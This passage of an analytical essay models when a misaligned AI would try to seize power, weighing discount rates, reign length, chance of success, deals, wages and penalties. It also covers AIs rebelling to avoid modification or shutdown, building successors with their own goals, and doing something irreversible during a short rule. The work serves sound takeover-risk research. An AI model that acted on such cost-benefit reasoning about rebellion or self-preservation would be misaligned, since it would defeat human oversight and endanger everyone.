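Many current AI systems have much less security than that, because developers replace them within a year or two. If an AI with a 2% discount rate would keep its share for only one year on average, a 0.6% chance of success would be enough to tempt it to seek a ten-year reign. The patient AI, which refused a guaranteed 220-year reign when its share was secure, would now accept about a 0.02% chance of one. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) similarly notes that misaligned AI systems have little to lose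 by rebelling if people would otherwise modify them or shut them down. An AI facing replacement might also try to create a successor with its own goals. Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* therefore considers deals most useful with an AI that is unlikely to succeed at rebelling or at creating such a successor.

An AI might also doubt that people would keep their promises. In Finnveden's *Notes on cooperating with unaligned AI*, people sincerely offer an AI half of all future resources. There might be a 50% chance that they follow through, and the AI might halve the value again because it can't fully trust its evidence. The offer would then be worth 12.5% of everything, just enough to deter an attempt at permanent takeover with a 10% chance of success.

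People could offer much less in such a deal if permanence were in doubt. At the same level of trust, they would have to offer the patient AI more than 40% of all resources to prevent that attempt if success meant permanent rule. An offer of about 5% would be enough if success brought only a 10% chance of permanent rule and otherwise a reign averaging 220 years. This assumes that the AI values resources in proportion to their quantity and would keep receiving its share for as long as it cared about having it.

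*A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* recommends considering deals that people can verifiably complete in the near term, which would avoid the need for long-term trust. But to replace a permanent 5% share, an immediate reward would have to be worth as much as 2.5 years of controlling the world to the AI with a 2% discount rate, and 500 years to the patient one. Near-term deals therefore seem realistic mainly with AIs whose wants take few resources to satisfy.

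### Diminishing returns and penalties

An AI whose wants take few resources to satisfy has less reason to seize power, because *s* measures how much the AI values its share rather than how many resources it receives. A thousandth of the world's resources might give an AI 90% of what it wants each year. It would then need a 90% chance of success to be tempted by permanent rule, and it would refuse a 220-year reign at any chance of success, even with a discount rate of 2%. In *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks*, Shulman (2010) suggested building systems with demands that people could satisfy with few resources, in case people couldn't make AI reliably safe.

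The result is different if the AI gets diminishing returns from its lifetime total. *Risk-Averse AIs* proposes training AI systems to value wealth according to a formula such as

$$u(w) = 1 - e^{-0.01w}$$

where *w* is the present value in dollars of everything the AI owns and expects to receive. This AI would prefer a 51% chance of receiving about $394 to a 50% chance of controlling the universe. If it discounted future payments at 10% a year, a wage of about 10 cents a day would be enough.

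The length of its rule would hardly matter to such an AI. The world produces nearly $300 billion of goods and services a day, so controlling the world for even one day could give the AI almost everything it valued. The risk of failure would still deter it. But if it were more confident of winning than of receiving its wages, it might seize power even if it expected to lose that power within a week.

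A penalty for failure would make the AI more cautious. Suppose failure would set back its goals by as much as cooperation would have advanced them. With a 2% discount rate, the required chance of success rises from 6% to 12% for a 220-year reign and from 30% to 46% for a ten-year one. For the patient AI with a 10% chance of permanence, the required chance of success rises from 42% to 59%. If people would also punish the AI when its rule ended, a short reign would be even less attractive, because the punishment would come sooner. However, Finnveden advises against threatening AI systems and prefers deals that benefit both sides.

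### Goals that need only a short reign

Some goals don't require lasting power. An AI might want to send copies of itself to other stars, and its later defeat on Earth wouldn't bring them back. Suppose this would take ten years of control, the AI doesn't care when it happens, and cooperating would give it a 5% chance of sending the copies without seizing power. If its rule would last 220 years on average, it would have a 96% chance of ruling for at least ten, so it would need only about a 5% chance of seizing power to match its odds from cooperating. If its rule would last just ten years on average, it would need about a 14% chance. A very patient AI could therefore be willing to risk seizing power even for a short time, if it could do something irreversible while it ruled.

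Other goals need protection indefinitely. Finnveden imagines AI systems that want their original data centre to keep recording high rewards forever. Holding power briefly would be almost useless to them. They might gain more from a promise by the company that owned the data centre to keep recording those rewards, if they believed it.

### If the AI misjudges its prospects

The AI's decision to seize power depends on how long it expects to rule, which may differ from how long it actually could. Carlsmith assumes that the AI estimates its chances fairly well. If it overestimated them, it might seize power for a reign that wasn't worth having even by its own standards. Good reasons to expect AI rule to be short would therefore deter an attempt only if the AI knew about them and found them convincing.

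Errors become more dangerous when many AI systems face the same choice. Suppose that ten patient AI systems would each try to seize power only if they thought they had at least a 42% chance of success, and that their real chance is 30%. If their estimates are right on average, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, each has about a 12% chance of being confident enough to try. If they err independently, there is about a 70% chance that at least one of them tries. If they are copies that make the same error, there is about a 12% chance that all ten try together, and otherwise none of them tries.
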